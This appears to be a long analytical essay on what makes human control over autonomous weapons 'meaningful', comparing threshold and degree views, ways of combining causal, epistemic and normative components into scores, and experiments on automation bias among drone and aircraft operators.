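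In an earlier version, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) explains how to write the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities, and the "then" part gives the required level of human control. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of a higher level because it makes the weapon less predictable.

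The 2020 version proposes exceptions along these lines:

| Use | Level | Why less is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Purely defensive weapons against objects such as incoming missiles | 4 | Control over each interception would be dangerously slow |
| Targets that people chose in advance, where a weak link makes levels 1 and 2 impracticable | 3 | The human only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
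| Targets that turn up during a mission in a simple setting such as the high seas, again with a weak link | 3 | People took the main decision at the start, and someone can still check for changes |

Level 5 stays forbidden unless the area and the time are so narrow that every targeting decision is reliably traceable to a human.

A small change of wording narrowed the exception for level 4. The 2019 version covered weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles", which could include a gun that fires at people who approach a base. The 2020 version excludes such a gun because it limits the exception to defence against objects.

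The exception for missile defence can be justified in two ways. The first is that the need for speed outweighs the loss of control, since people will die if the rocket lands. The second is that the human's role is still filled. The decision to destroy a rocket is not a decision to kill a person. The system repeats a few simple actions in predictable surroundings, supervised by someone who can shut it down, and whoever switched it on can be held responsible for what it does. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the need for speed, but their policy requires the second justification because it allows exceptions only where the human's whole role is still filled.

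The second justification is convincing for rockets but not for aircraft with people in them. Sharkey cites the Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft as an example of the errors that a quick veto produces. A defence that can't reliably distinguish a missile from an aircraft therefore shouldn't qualify, even if its makers intend it only for missiles.

The exceptions for level 3 are harder to justify. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 3 as a general policy because of automation bias, which also occurs at sea. It probably does less harm there, because the machine has fewer chances to mistake civilians for targets and the operator has fewer errors to catch.

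### Is a moving threshold still a threshold?

A threshold can depend on context and still be a threshold. For example, a rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear may allow 100 kilometres an hour on a sunny day, and the same rule may allow only 20 in thick fog. Amoroso and Tamburrini's threshold works in the same way, since the human's role is fixed and only the level of control needed to secure it varies.

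It is different if the threshold moves because of what is at stake, as Miller allows. An emergency doesn't enable a driver rushing to hospital in the fog to stop any sooner. We might excuse the speed, but we would be weighing the danger against the emergency. Such weighing sets the point at which an attack becomes permissible, and we have seen that even the straight scale has such a point. To tell which sort of line we have, we can ask whether less control achieves the same thing in the new context, or whether we accept less because we need the weapon.

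Neither sort of line implies that control below it is worthless, and Amoroso and Tamburrini don't claim that it is. If their policy requires level 2 and an army provides only level 4, the army has broken the rule. But an operator who uses the level 4 veto to save a family has done something nobody could do at level 5. Someone who holds the degree view could therefore accept the whole policy as a rule for armies.

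*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* sets a minimum score for human control that rises as the target becomes more civilian. A hypothetical well-governed system with a score of 0.91 passes if the target is no more than 90 per cent civilian in character. For wholly civilian targets, such as hospitals and water supplies, the required score is 0.98, which none of the systems in the study reaches.

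The framework presents this result as the principle of distinction in quantitative form, but that can't be quite right. A system that scored 0.99 would pass, yet the law forbids attacking a working civilian hospital however well people control the weapon. So the context can raise or lower the required control only for targets that an army may lawfully attack.

Contexts also vary by degree. Civilian boats become more common as one moves from the open ocean, a simple setting, through fishing grounds and shipping lanes to a harbour. At some point one more boat would raise the required level of human control from 3 to 2, which brings back the complaint about nearly identical cases. A strict default doesn't remove this problem, but it limits the damage because doubtful cases get more human control than they may need rather than less.

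### The radar case on the scale

The three variants of the radar case fall on the scale roughly as follows.

| Variant | Level | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Ideal if the operator knows the area and deliberates | Meets the default |
| B | 4 while the link works, 5 when it fails | Unacceptable | Fails the default, and no exception fits |
| C | 3 | Unacceptable | Fails the default, and no exception fits |

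A belongs at level 1 only if the munition strikes the radar that the operator has identified. If it might home in on a different radar nearby, the munition helps select the target and the operator can only call it back, so A is closer to level 4.

B remains a problem even over open sea with only enemy warships in the area, where it could meet the tracking condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to approve each strike on a crewed ship, partly to check whether the people on board have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. This seems a good reason for caution, since a munition that detects only radar signals cannot detect a white flag.

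C would come closer to an exception if people had chosen the radars beforehand and the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed. But the operator in C has never studied the area, so they have nothing to compare the label with.

Variants B and C seemed very hard to compare, and the levels rank C higher only because they leave out what the operator knows. C would still be at level 3 if its operator had live video and ten minutes for each strike. Sharkey can ignore the ranking because both variants fall below the threshold. Deciding which is worse requires judging how much a veto over each strike is worth when the operator understands almost nothing about the target.

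## Whether more of one component can make up for less of another

In variant C of the radar case, the operator can refuse every strike but knows almost nothing about any of them. To say whether this is more control than the operator has in variant B, we have to decide how to weigh the power to refuse against the lack of knowledge. An aggregation rule does this by combining the causal, epistemic and normative components into one verdict or score, such as the number c used for control earlier. Some rules allow compensation, meaning that more of one component can make up for less of another, and others don't.

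### Four rules

Suppose that each component has a score from 0 to 1.

| Rule | How it works | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The weights add up to 1. | Full, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the three scores and take the cube root. | Partial: doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
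| Lowest value | Take the smallest of the three scores. | None |
| Dominance | Rank one weapon above another if it is better on at least one component and worse on none. | None, and no ranking if each weapon is better on something |

People who measure the wellbeing of countries also have to decide whether a high income can make up for a ruined environment. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods using ten invented countries. One country scores 0 on both environmental measures but does well on life expectancy, education and income, and its average is 0.47. Another scores between 0.19 and 0.66 on everything and averages 0.44. The first country ranks above the second by average score but below it by lowest score.

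With equal weights, the first three rules in the table belong to one family, M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p). If p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest value. Lowering p makes it harder for strong components to make up for a weak one, so compensation is also a matter of degree.

The choice of rule for combining the components is separate from the choice between the threshold view and the degree view. Someone can add up the components and set a threshold for the total, or take the lowest score and hold that every increase in it counts. The second combination is a little awkward for the degree view, because if an operator's knowledge has the lowest score, a better recall link doesn't increase control until the knowledge improves. Liebig's law describes the same pattern in crops,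 whose growth is limited by the scarcest nutrient.

### Scoring variants B and C

The following scores are illustrative, since nobody has measured anything like them. B scores 0.5 on each component. C scores 0.9 on the causal component, 0.1 on the epistemic and 0.8 on the normative. The last column uses a pass mark of 0.45.

| Rule | B | C | Ahead | Does C pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.60 | C | Yes |
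| Sum with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.42 | B | No |
| Lowest value | 0.50 | 0.10 | B | No |
| Dominance | – | – | Neither | No verdict |

B passes under every rule that produces a score, because its three component scores are equal and any average of them is that same number. C passes under one rule and fails under three, although the munition and its operator are the same each time.

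The weights matter as much as the rule. If the epistemic component has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, C scores 0.85 − 0.75w. C beats B when w is below about 0.47 and fails when w is above about 0.53. In the family of means above, B and C tie when p is about 0.4. A government and a campaign group may therefore agree on every fact about C and still disagree about it because they use different weights or rules.

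C's 0.8 on the normative component is the score most open to challenge. It is reasonable if it reflects the operator's authority to refuse and duty to answer for the result. But the normative component also includes weighing moral reasons, and an operator who sees only a label has hardly any reasons to weigh. If we lower the 0.8 to 0.3, C's average drops to 0.43, which is below both B's average and the pass mark. With equal weights, C is ahead only if its normative score is above 0.5.

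The components don't vary independently. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes control as a sequence that begins with awareness, meaning knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings. This knowledge informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and together with those limits it allows people to predict what the weapon will do. If this is right, adding up separate scores for three components gives knowledge too little weight, unless the other scores already reflect the effects of poor knowledge.

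### What the numbers have to mean

Adding scores, weighted or not, makes sense only if we can compare a step of 0.1 on one component with a step of 0.1 on another. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden 2023) examines this problem for words like "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several things. Multiplying the scores doesn't require comparable steps, but each scale needs a real zero point. Using the lowest score as the overall score requires us to compare levels across components, so that we can say whether an operator's knowledge is lower than the operator's power. Dominance requires only an order within each component.

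Suppose we measure knowledge in units a third as large, so that B scores 1.5 on it and C scores 0.3. B now has the higher sum, 2.5 to 2.0. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The geometric mean still puts B ahead by the same ratio as before, but it depends on where we set zero. If we decide that even an ignorant operator knows a little and add 0.2 to both original knowledge scores, C has the higher geometric mean, 0.60 to 0.56.

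The causal component has a natural zero, because an operator may have no chance of preventing a strike. It is much less clear what would count as zero knowledge, or whether one operator can know twice as much as another. We may only be able to rank operators by how much they know.

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses concepts whose dimensions are measured on different kinds of scale. Reducing the better-measured dimension to an order discards information, while inventing distances for the others is arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that several plausible conditions on an overall ranking cannot all hold when the scales differ in kind. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem depends on too strict an idea of measurement. If they are right, an overall ranking of weapons is possible, but they don't offer a method for finding it.

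Dominance avoids these difficulties, but it often gives no ranking. Suppose variant A scores 0.8 on the causal component and 0.9 on the other two. Its operator is far better placed than the one in C, but C scores 0.9 on the causal component because no strike happens without approval. Dominance therefore doesn't rank A above C.

Ranking munitions by which scores higher on more components doesn't work well either. C ranks above B because it scores higher on two of the three components. If a munition D scores 0.95, 0.3 and 0.4, B ranks above D because it scores higher on knowledge and the normative component, and D ranks above C because it scores higher on power and knowledge. The ranking is then circular, so a commander can't use it to choose among the three.

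The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this sort of trouble is general. Suppose that we have at least three weapons and only an order within each component. Then no rule can do all of the following, whatever the scores happen to be:

- rank all the weapons without gaps or circles
- put one weapon above another if it is better on every component
- compare two weapons by looking only at how those two do
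- prevent any single component from always deciding

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the best responses are to accept gaps or circles in the overall ranking, or to use more information than how the cases rank on each component. With more information, several rules for combining the components usually remain acceptable, so they conclude that comparisons such as "healthier" are often vague. "More control" is probably vague in the same way. It may be indeterminate whether B or C involves more control, even though A clearly involves more than B.

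This is compatible with the degree view, which doesn't require ranking every pair of weapons. It is a bigger problem for a treaty body that wants to apply a pass mark, because the body has to choose one of the acceptable rules, and that choice could determine whether many weapons pass or fail.

### A score for cyber weapons

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, by Mansi Ganga Nayak and colleagues, applies a weighted sum to real operations. It scores the state that deploys a cyber weapon on five dimensions.

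| Dimension | What earns full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has established how the system behaves in all the conditions it may meet | 0.25 |
| Predict | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 |
| Override | An operator can abort at any time | 0.30 |
| Time | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 |
| Audit | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.10 |

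The score is 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A. In this report's terms, the causal component (Override and Time) has a weight of about 0.4, the epistemic component 0.5, and the normative component only 0.1.

Nayak and colleagues give Override the largest weight, 0.30, because the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the Red Cross both emphasise the ability to stop a system. They also cite a study in which panels discussing autonomous weapons most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as values. The exact figure can't be derived from these sources. Nayak and colleagues looked for published weights but found none that fitted their dimensions, and they call the number a design choice.

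They derive the pass mark from an imaginary system that only just satisfies the law. Its Override score is 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Its other four scores equal π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. The pass mark is this system's weighted total, 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R). With R = 15 and π = 0.85, that is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875.

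Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15 and that the threshold is a design choice as well. R also seems to have little to do with Override. The ratio concerns how much harm an advantage can justify, and it is hard to see why a ratio of 15 should require an operator's ability to abort to score 0.93.

The eleven documented operations score between 0.19 and 0.66. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure for years, scores highest, and Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, scores 0.44. No operation scores above 0.70 on any dimension, so none could reach 0.875 under any choice of weights.

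Only the hypothetical well-governed system passes, with a score of 0.91. To check the scoring, Nayak and colleagues had three separate instances of a language model rate all the cases. Under those ratings, every documented operation still failed, but the hypothetical system failed too because it scored only 0.80 to 0.82.

Two data-wiping attacks in the sample, NotPetya and WhisperGate, both score 0.23 overall, even though NotPetya scores nearly twice as high on Override (0.29 against 0.15). WhisperGate makes up the difference mainly through higher scores on Understand (0.30 against 0.20) and Predict (0.25 against 0.15).

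Nayak and colleagues' scoring lets a gain on one dimension offset a loss on another, although they write that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". They infer this from the fact that raising a score never lowers the total, but that doesn't rule out offsetting. In an example from their footnote, a system with 1.0 on four dimensions and 0.60 on Override gets a total of 0.88 and passes, though its Override score is far below the 0.93 that they derive from the law.

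They therefore require checking each dimension, as well as the total, against the imaginary system. This solves the problem, but any system that matches the imaginary one on every dimension also reaches its total, whatever the weights. The total is therefore redundant, and the test amounts to a list of five minimums.

The justification for the weights doesn't fit a sum either. Nayak and colleagues argue that Override is especially important, but weights in a sum set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.30 for the ability to abort and 0.25 for understanding, 0.12 more understanding makes up for 0.10 less ability to abort, and no one has argued for that rate. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) reports advice from earlier work that, when weights are meant to express importance, the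 rules used should not let a gain in one component fully make up for a loss in another.

A standard can set a minimum for each component and also require a sufficient total. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol from a research lab at the bank Santander, scores the risks of automating a job. The job first has to pass five gates, each with a limit of 0.70. Then a weighted average of four risks has to stay below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate but fails the stricter limit on the average, so the protocol recommends keeping a human involved.

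For weapons, we could require at least 0.3 on each component and an average of at least 0.45. B would pass, and C would fail because its operator knows too little. A munition with 0.35 on every component would meet each minimum but fail on the average. Above the minimums, more power could still make up for less knowledge. This rule seems better than a plain sum, although someone would have to justify two sets of numbers instead of one.

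### Knowing that the weapon is reliable

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kate Devitt gives a reason for requiring a minimum of knowledge in particular. She holds that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits the context. An expert archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull has meaningful control over the arrow, but a novice who shoots rashly doesn't, however much the novice wants to hit the bullseye.

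We can turn this into an argument against compensation. To control an outcome, a person must be able to bring about what they intend, which requires some idea of what each choice will lead to. An operator who doesn't know whether the weapon works in the place where it is being used lacks that knowledge. More power gives this operator more choices with unknown effects, so it doesn't make up for the missing knowledge.

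The knowledge also has to be "safe, not lucky", as Devitt puts it, which is why the television viewer didn't know who had won Wimbledon. In war, an enemy may feed a tank gunner false data that show civilians in front of the target. If civilians happen to be there, the gunner is right only by luck. A commander who trusts a munition because it worked in the desert may likewise turn out to be right about a city without having known.

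An operator could meet this condition without understanding the weapon's software. Devitt draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even when the believer can't explain the process. Most people can't say how a thermometer works but still learn the temperature from one. An operator could likewise know from thorough tests under similar conditions that a weapon is reliable.

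The argument is convincing for an operator who knows nothing, but less so for one who knows a little. An operator who is 70 per cent sure that a weapon can recognise ambulances has more use for the ability to call it back than one who is certain. An operator can also use power to gain knowledge. With a working link, they can keep the munition circling while a colleague checks the map, which raises the epistemic score instead of making up for a low one.

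So knowledge may be irreplaceable even if there is no sharp minimum, as with the geometric mean. Devitt's wording fits both views, since it first describes the novice archer as "not in meaningful control" and shortly afterwards as lacking "full control". Devitt also lets the standard vary with the risk. An autonomous drone could navigate on beliefs that are merely probable, but it would need knowledge, with appropriate human input, to select a target for a lethal attack.

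The ICRC treats knowledge as a separate condition in its proposals for new law. It wants to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, its proposed requirements include human supervision and the ability to intervene. Even a perfect off switch would therefore not exempt an unpredictable weapon from the ban. The reason is partly legal, since commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, which they can't do without knowing what it might do.

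### All of one and none of the other

An operator who scores 1 for power, 0 for knowledge and, generously, 1 on the normative component gets a total of 0.67 with equal weights, well above the pass mark of 0.45. The geometric mean and the lowest value are both 0. Anyone who agrees with Article 36 about the person at the fire button must either reject the equal-weight sum or give that person a very low normative score.

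The cyber score has the same weakness. Full marks on Override, Time and Audit, with zero on Understand and Predict, add up to 0.50. If the most civilian-looking target has a 30 per cent chance of being civilian, the pass mark is 0.49. A state that did not know what its weapon would do or whom it would attack would therefore pass on the total, and would fail only because each dimension is also checked separately.

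An analyst might have perfect live video of the munition in variant B and know exactly how it works, but be unable to start, limit or stop it. The equal-weight total could again be 0.67, yet the analyst has no control over the strike. A person who is totally ignorant or totally powerless seems to lack meaningful control, which counts against any rule that lets more of one component fully make up for a lack of another.

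Wood (2026) appears to disagree about powerlessness, arguing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop after release, if they set suitable limits beforehand. Suppose you can set your office thermostat only in the morning. A colleague with a medical condition visits later, and the thermostat cools the room because you are wearing a thick sweater. For Wood, you controlled the thermostat all day and simply forgot about your colleague.

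But the thermostat's owner exercised power early, by choosing the setting, so their causal score is above zero, whereas the analyst never had any power. Wood's example shows that good foresight can make up for the lack of a recall link, which is a more limited kind of compensation.

Suppose the only aim is to prevent wrongful strikes. Let f be the share of dangerous situations that the commander foresees and rules out before release, let n be the share of the rest that the operator notices in time, and let r be the chance that a recall reaches the weapon. The share of dangerous situations that people prevent is then f + (1 − f) × n × r.

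| Case | f | n | r | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with no foresight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| B with a perfect link | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A perfect link, but nobody watching | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good foresight and no link | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 |

Foresight and recall can each prevent the same strike, so more of one can make up for less of the other. But recalling a munition requires someone to notice the danger first, so a better communications link doesn't help if nobody is watching. Whether one component can make up for another therefore depends on how they work together in a particular attack. A rule that simply adds an epistemic score to a causal one misses this, because foresight and noticing are both kinds of knowledge, but only foresight can substitute for the link.

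Foresight also has limits. The owner of the thermostat could have remembered the colleague, but no commander can know where refugees will be in the fifth hour of a search. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2020), a joint publication of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, therefore proposes combining limits on how a weapon is used, controls on its surroundings, and human supervision.

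Powerlessness may also reduce knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about perceptions, not actual knowledge, but they suggest that an operator who can't affect the outcome may not stay as well informed as the analyst in our example.

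Most definitions favor limiting how far one component can make up for another, because they require something of each. The definition from iPRAW, a research network that advised the talks in Geneva, includes both an understanding of the situation and options for intervention, and Liu and Xu consider it insufficient to concentrate on a single dimension. None of these definitions rules out trade-offs once every component is adequate.

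### Adding up several people's control

In an army, different people usually hold the different components. Suppose the following three are involved in one attack, again with invented scores.

| Person | Causal | Epistemic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Operator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Commander | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If we take the team's best score on each component and then the lowest of these, the team scores 0.9. If we take each person's lowest score and then the highest of those, the result is 0.2. The team passes easily, although none of its members would pass alone.

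The first calculation is correct only if the three communicate well enough to act like one person. Suppose four steps each succeed nine times out of ten: the analyst spots the refugees, the warning reaches the commander in time, the commander's order reaches the operator in time, and the recall works. The team then prevents the strike about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). In variant C, with five seconds for each strike, hardly any message would get through, and the operator would in effect be alone.

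Extra operators help more when any one of them can cancel the strike. If two operators each notice half of all dangers, and do so independently, together they catch 75 per cent. But if they watch the same screen and trust the same software, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the second operator adds little.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whose work Nayak and colleagues cite, locates control in the whole process of choosing and attacking targets rather than at the moment of firing. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases can't substitute for control in use. This is right about dangers that appear only after release, which planning can't remove. It is too strong as a general claim, because a planner who keeps a munition away from a hospital protects the patients whether or not anybody is watching later.

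What people need to be responsible is harder to add up when it is split between them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) summarises the tracing condition as a link to the technical and moral understanding of "some relevant humans". On that wording, programmers could supply the technical understanding and commanders the moral understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own condition requires at least one person to have both. That seems better for assigning responsibility, because otherwise the relatives of the dead might find nobody who both knew of the danger and had a say in the attack.

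An army can meet the stricter condition without giving one person every job. The programmers can teach the commander where the weapon fails, and the commander can refuse to use it until they do. Unlike adding up the scores in the table, this teaching raises the commander's own epistemic score.

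## When a human's part in an attack is morally empty

In variant C of the radar case, the munition strikes only if an operator approves, but the operator's part may still be morally empty. A person's part in an attack is morally empty if it serves none of the purposes for which people want human control. To test this, suppose the army replaced the operator with a device that pressed "approve" five seconds after each label appeared. If this made no difference to the civilians near the radars, the relatives of the dead or anyone else whom human control should protect, the operator's part was empty.

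On the threshold view, a person's part can be empty even if it involves some control, whereas on the degree view it is empty only if it involves none. Someone who holds the degree view can agree that C is a terrible arrangement but will usually consider "empty" an exaggeration.

Four things could make the operator's part empty:

- Nothing the operator does would change the outcome.
- The operator lacks the facts that count for or against the strike.
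- The operator has no time to weigh those facts.
- The operator isn't free to refuse.

If one of these begins at a definite point while the operator still has some control, that supports the threshold view. It doesn't support that view if it begins only when the operator has no control, because control can also fall to zero if it is a matter of degree.

### Whether a refusal would change anything

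If the "refuse" button doesn't work, pressing it protects nobody, and the human's part is to that extent morally empty. This kind of emptiness seems to be a threshold rather than a matter of degree, because a button either works or it doesn't. In C, the operator's button works, so refusing stops the strike.

But many arrangements fall between a working button and a dead one. Suppose the software passes every refused emitter on to a second operator, who approves 90 per cent of them. The first operator's refusal then prevents the strike one time in ten. If a third operator sees whatever the second refuses, and also approves 90 per cent, the first refusal prevents the strike one time in a hundred. The first refusal matters less with each added operator, but it always has some chance of preventing the strike.

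### Facts that could change the decision

The operator in C sees only a label. The theory of rational choice provides a good argument for treating this mark as a threshold, even though people can know more or less about a target. A fact helps someone decide only if it could change the decision.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the emitters labelled as military radars are military, and that hitting a civilian radar is four times as bad as destroying a military one is good. Approving a strike then makes sense only if the operator is at least 80 per cent sure that the radar is military. The army then gives the operator a picture of the radar. The picture's reliability, q, is the chance that it correctly shows whether the radar is military or civilian, so a picture with a q of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If the picture indicates a civilian radar, the probability that the radar is military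 falls from 0.95 to 0.95(1 − q) / (0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q). The last column of the table gives the average gain per strike from having the picture, counting one destroyed military radar as 1.

| q | Probability that the radar is military after a "civilian" picture | Best decision after that picture | Value of having the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Approve | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | Approve | 0 |
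| 0.8 | 0.83 | Approve | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | Refuse | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0 | Refuse | 0.2 |

The picture has no value until q reaches about 0.83, because below that the operator should approve regardless of what it shows. Above that, its value rises from zero without a jump. This floor appears even though the only purpose is to avoid mistakes, the purpose that seemed to fit the degree view best.

However, this threshold applies only to one decision. If only 80 per cent of the labels were right, any picture better than a coin toss would help. An operator who works in many different places faces many different thresholds, and the average value of better pictures across all of them rises much more smoothly. Pictures that are useless individually can also be useful together. One picture with a q of 0.75 shouldn't change the operator's mind, but two independent ones that both suggest a civilian radar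 lower the probability that the label is right to 0.68, which is low enough to refuse.

### Time and freedom

The time a person has to respond also has a minimum, because nobody can respond to a strike that is over before they could react. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, give the examples of a driver who can't take over in time when a partly automated car can no longer handle the situation, and a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike.

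Above that point, the time needed depends on the task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?* gave people seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft by its wings, wing tips and tail. This is feasible because people only have to match three shapes against a guide. Judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm to people in a nearby block of flats is a different kind of task, and no guide gives the answer. The five seconds in C may be enough to notice that a label reads "weather station" but far too few to judge proportionality.

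More time would help the operator in C only if it allowed a call to someone who knew the area, because the operator would learn nothing more by looking at the label for longer.

Freedom to refuse comes in degrees, although it looks like the most clear-cut of the four marks because an army either permits refusals or doesn't. The operator in C has permission, but an army can still make refusing difficult or risky, which makes it less likely but not impossible. Approving might take one click while refusing takes a written report, or a third refusal in one shift might bring an angry call from the commander. At the extreme, an operator who refuses faces a court martial.

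Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could also instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from the people who wrote the procedure. An operator under such an order isn't really free but could still disobey and save somebody, so the operator's part isn't morally empty for the people near the radar.

The four marks therefore give the threshold view rather little support. Nearly all of their sharp cutoffs are at the bottom of the scale, and the one clear exception shifts depending on how reliable the label is and how serious a mistake would be.

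### Approving by reflex

An operator could be free of all four marks and still approve every strike without thinking. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the talks in Geneva, considers someone who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends. The United States held that this person exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

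This person closely resembles the one at Article 36's fire button, but the United States drew a different conclusion. Article 36 wanted a stronger kind of control, whereas the United States thought "control" was the wrong word and preferred to require appropriate levels of human judgement. By "control" it seems to have meant mainly the causal component, while "judgement" is closer to the epistemic and normative ones. To that extent, both sides agree about what the operator lacks but use different terms for it.

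The United States also argued that taking control away from people can better serve their intentions. Its example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Automating routine tasks could also give an operator more time to understand the situation. Both points are plausible, though an army could just as easily use the time saved to approve more strikes.

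*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American statement and distinguishes direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which depends on its design and testing. The operator in C has much direct control, but whether there is any indirect control depends on how well other people tested the labelling software.

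The phrase "little, if any" leaves open whether reflexive approval involves a small amount of judgement or none. Comparing the operator with the device that always presses "approve" helps to separate these cases. If the operator would have stopped on seeing the label "hospital", replacing the operator with the device would make things worse, so the operator's part isn't empty. It is empty for the purpose of avoiding mistakes only if nothing that might appear on the screen would make the operator stop.

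A high approval rate doesn't show that a human's part in an attack is morally empty. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations are right, a perfect operator approves those 990, and a careless one who refuses ten at random approves the same number. To tell the two apart, an army needs to check whether the operator refuses the wrong recommendations, for example by planting false ones in training.

Frequent refusals don't prove good judgement either. Kahn and colleagues recall the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

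### How people respond to wrong advice

Several experiments have tested what people do when a machine gives them bad advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

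| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than chance. Participants had even heard the robot say that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

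Participants had unlimited time to study the final picture, so a shortage of time doesn't explain these results. But they lacked information, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. They rated their confidence at only about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 49 among people who deferred to the robot and 66 among those who kept their own answer. In the second, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to follow an adviser you believe is better than you, but they were mistaken in believing that the robot was better.

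Unlike an automatic device, even these participants were less willing to change an answer when it was correct or when they had first identified civilians. But they were playing a game, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should test people with relevant expertise.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a test for a nonlinear relationship between people's background in AI and their reliance on its advice. The survey experiment included 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, got advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. An index combined their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. At the bottom of the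 index, an estimated 20 per cent of answers changed after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, someone who learns a little about AI may become more willing to follow it blindly, so gaining knowledge doesn't always improve control. This is a problem for a simple version of the degree view that counts every gain in knowledge as a gain in control.

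The estimates show no sudden step, but they are weak evidence against one. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a quadratic equation, which always produces a smooth curve. Their plain averages rise and fall similarly, but three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, so few people were near the top. A changed answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

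Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. These results look much better than Holbrook and colleagues', but Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the person, while Kahn and colleagues' figures seem to include cases in which the adviser agreed with a mistake the person had already made.

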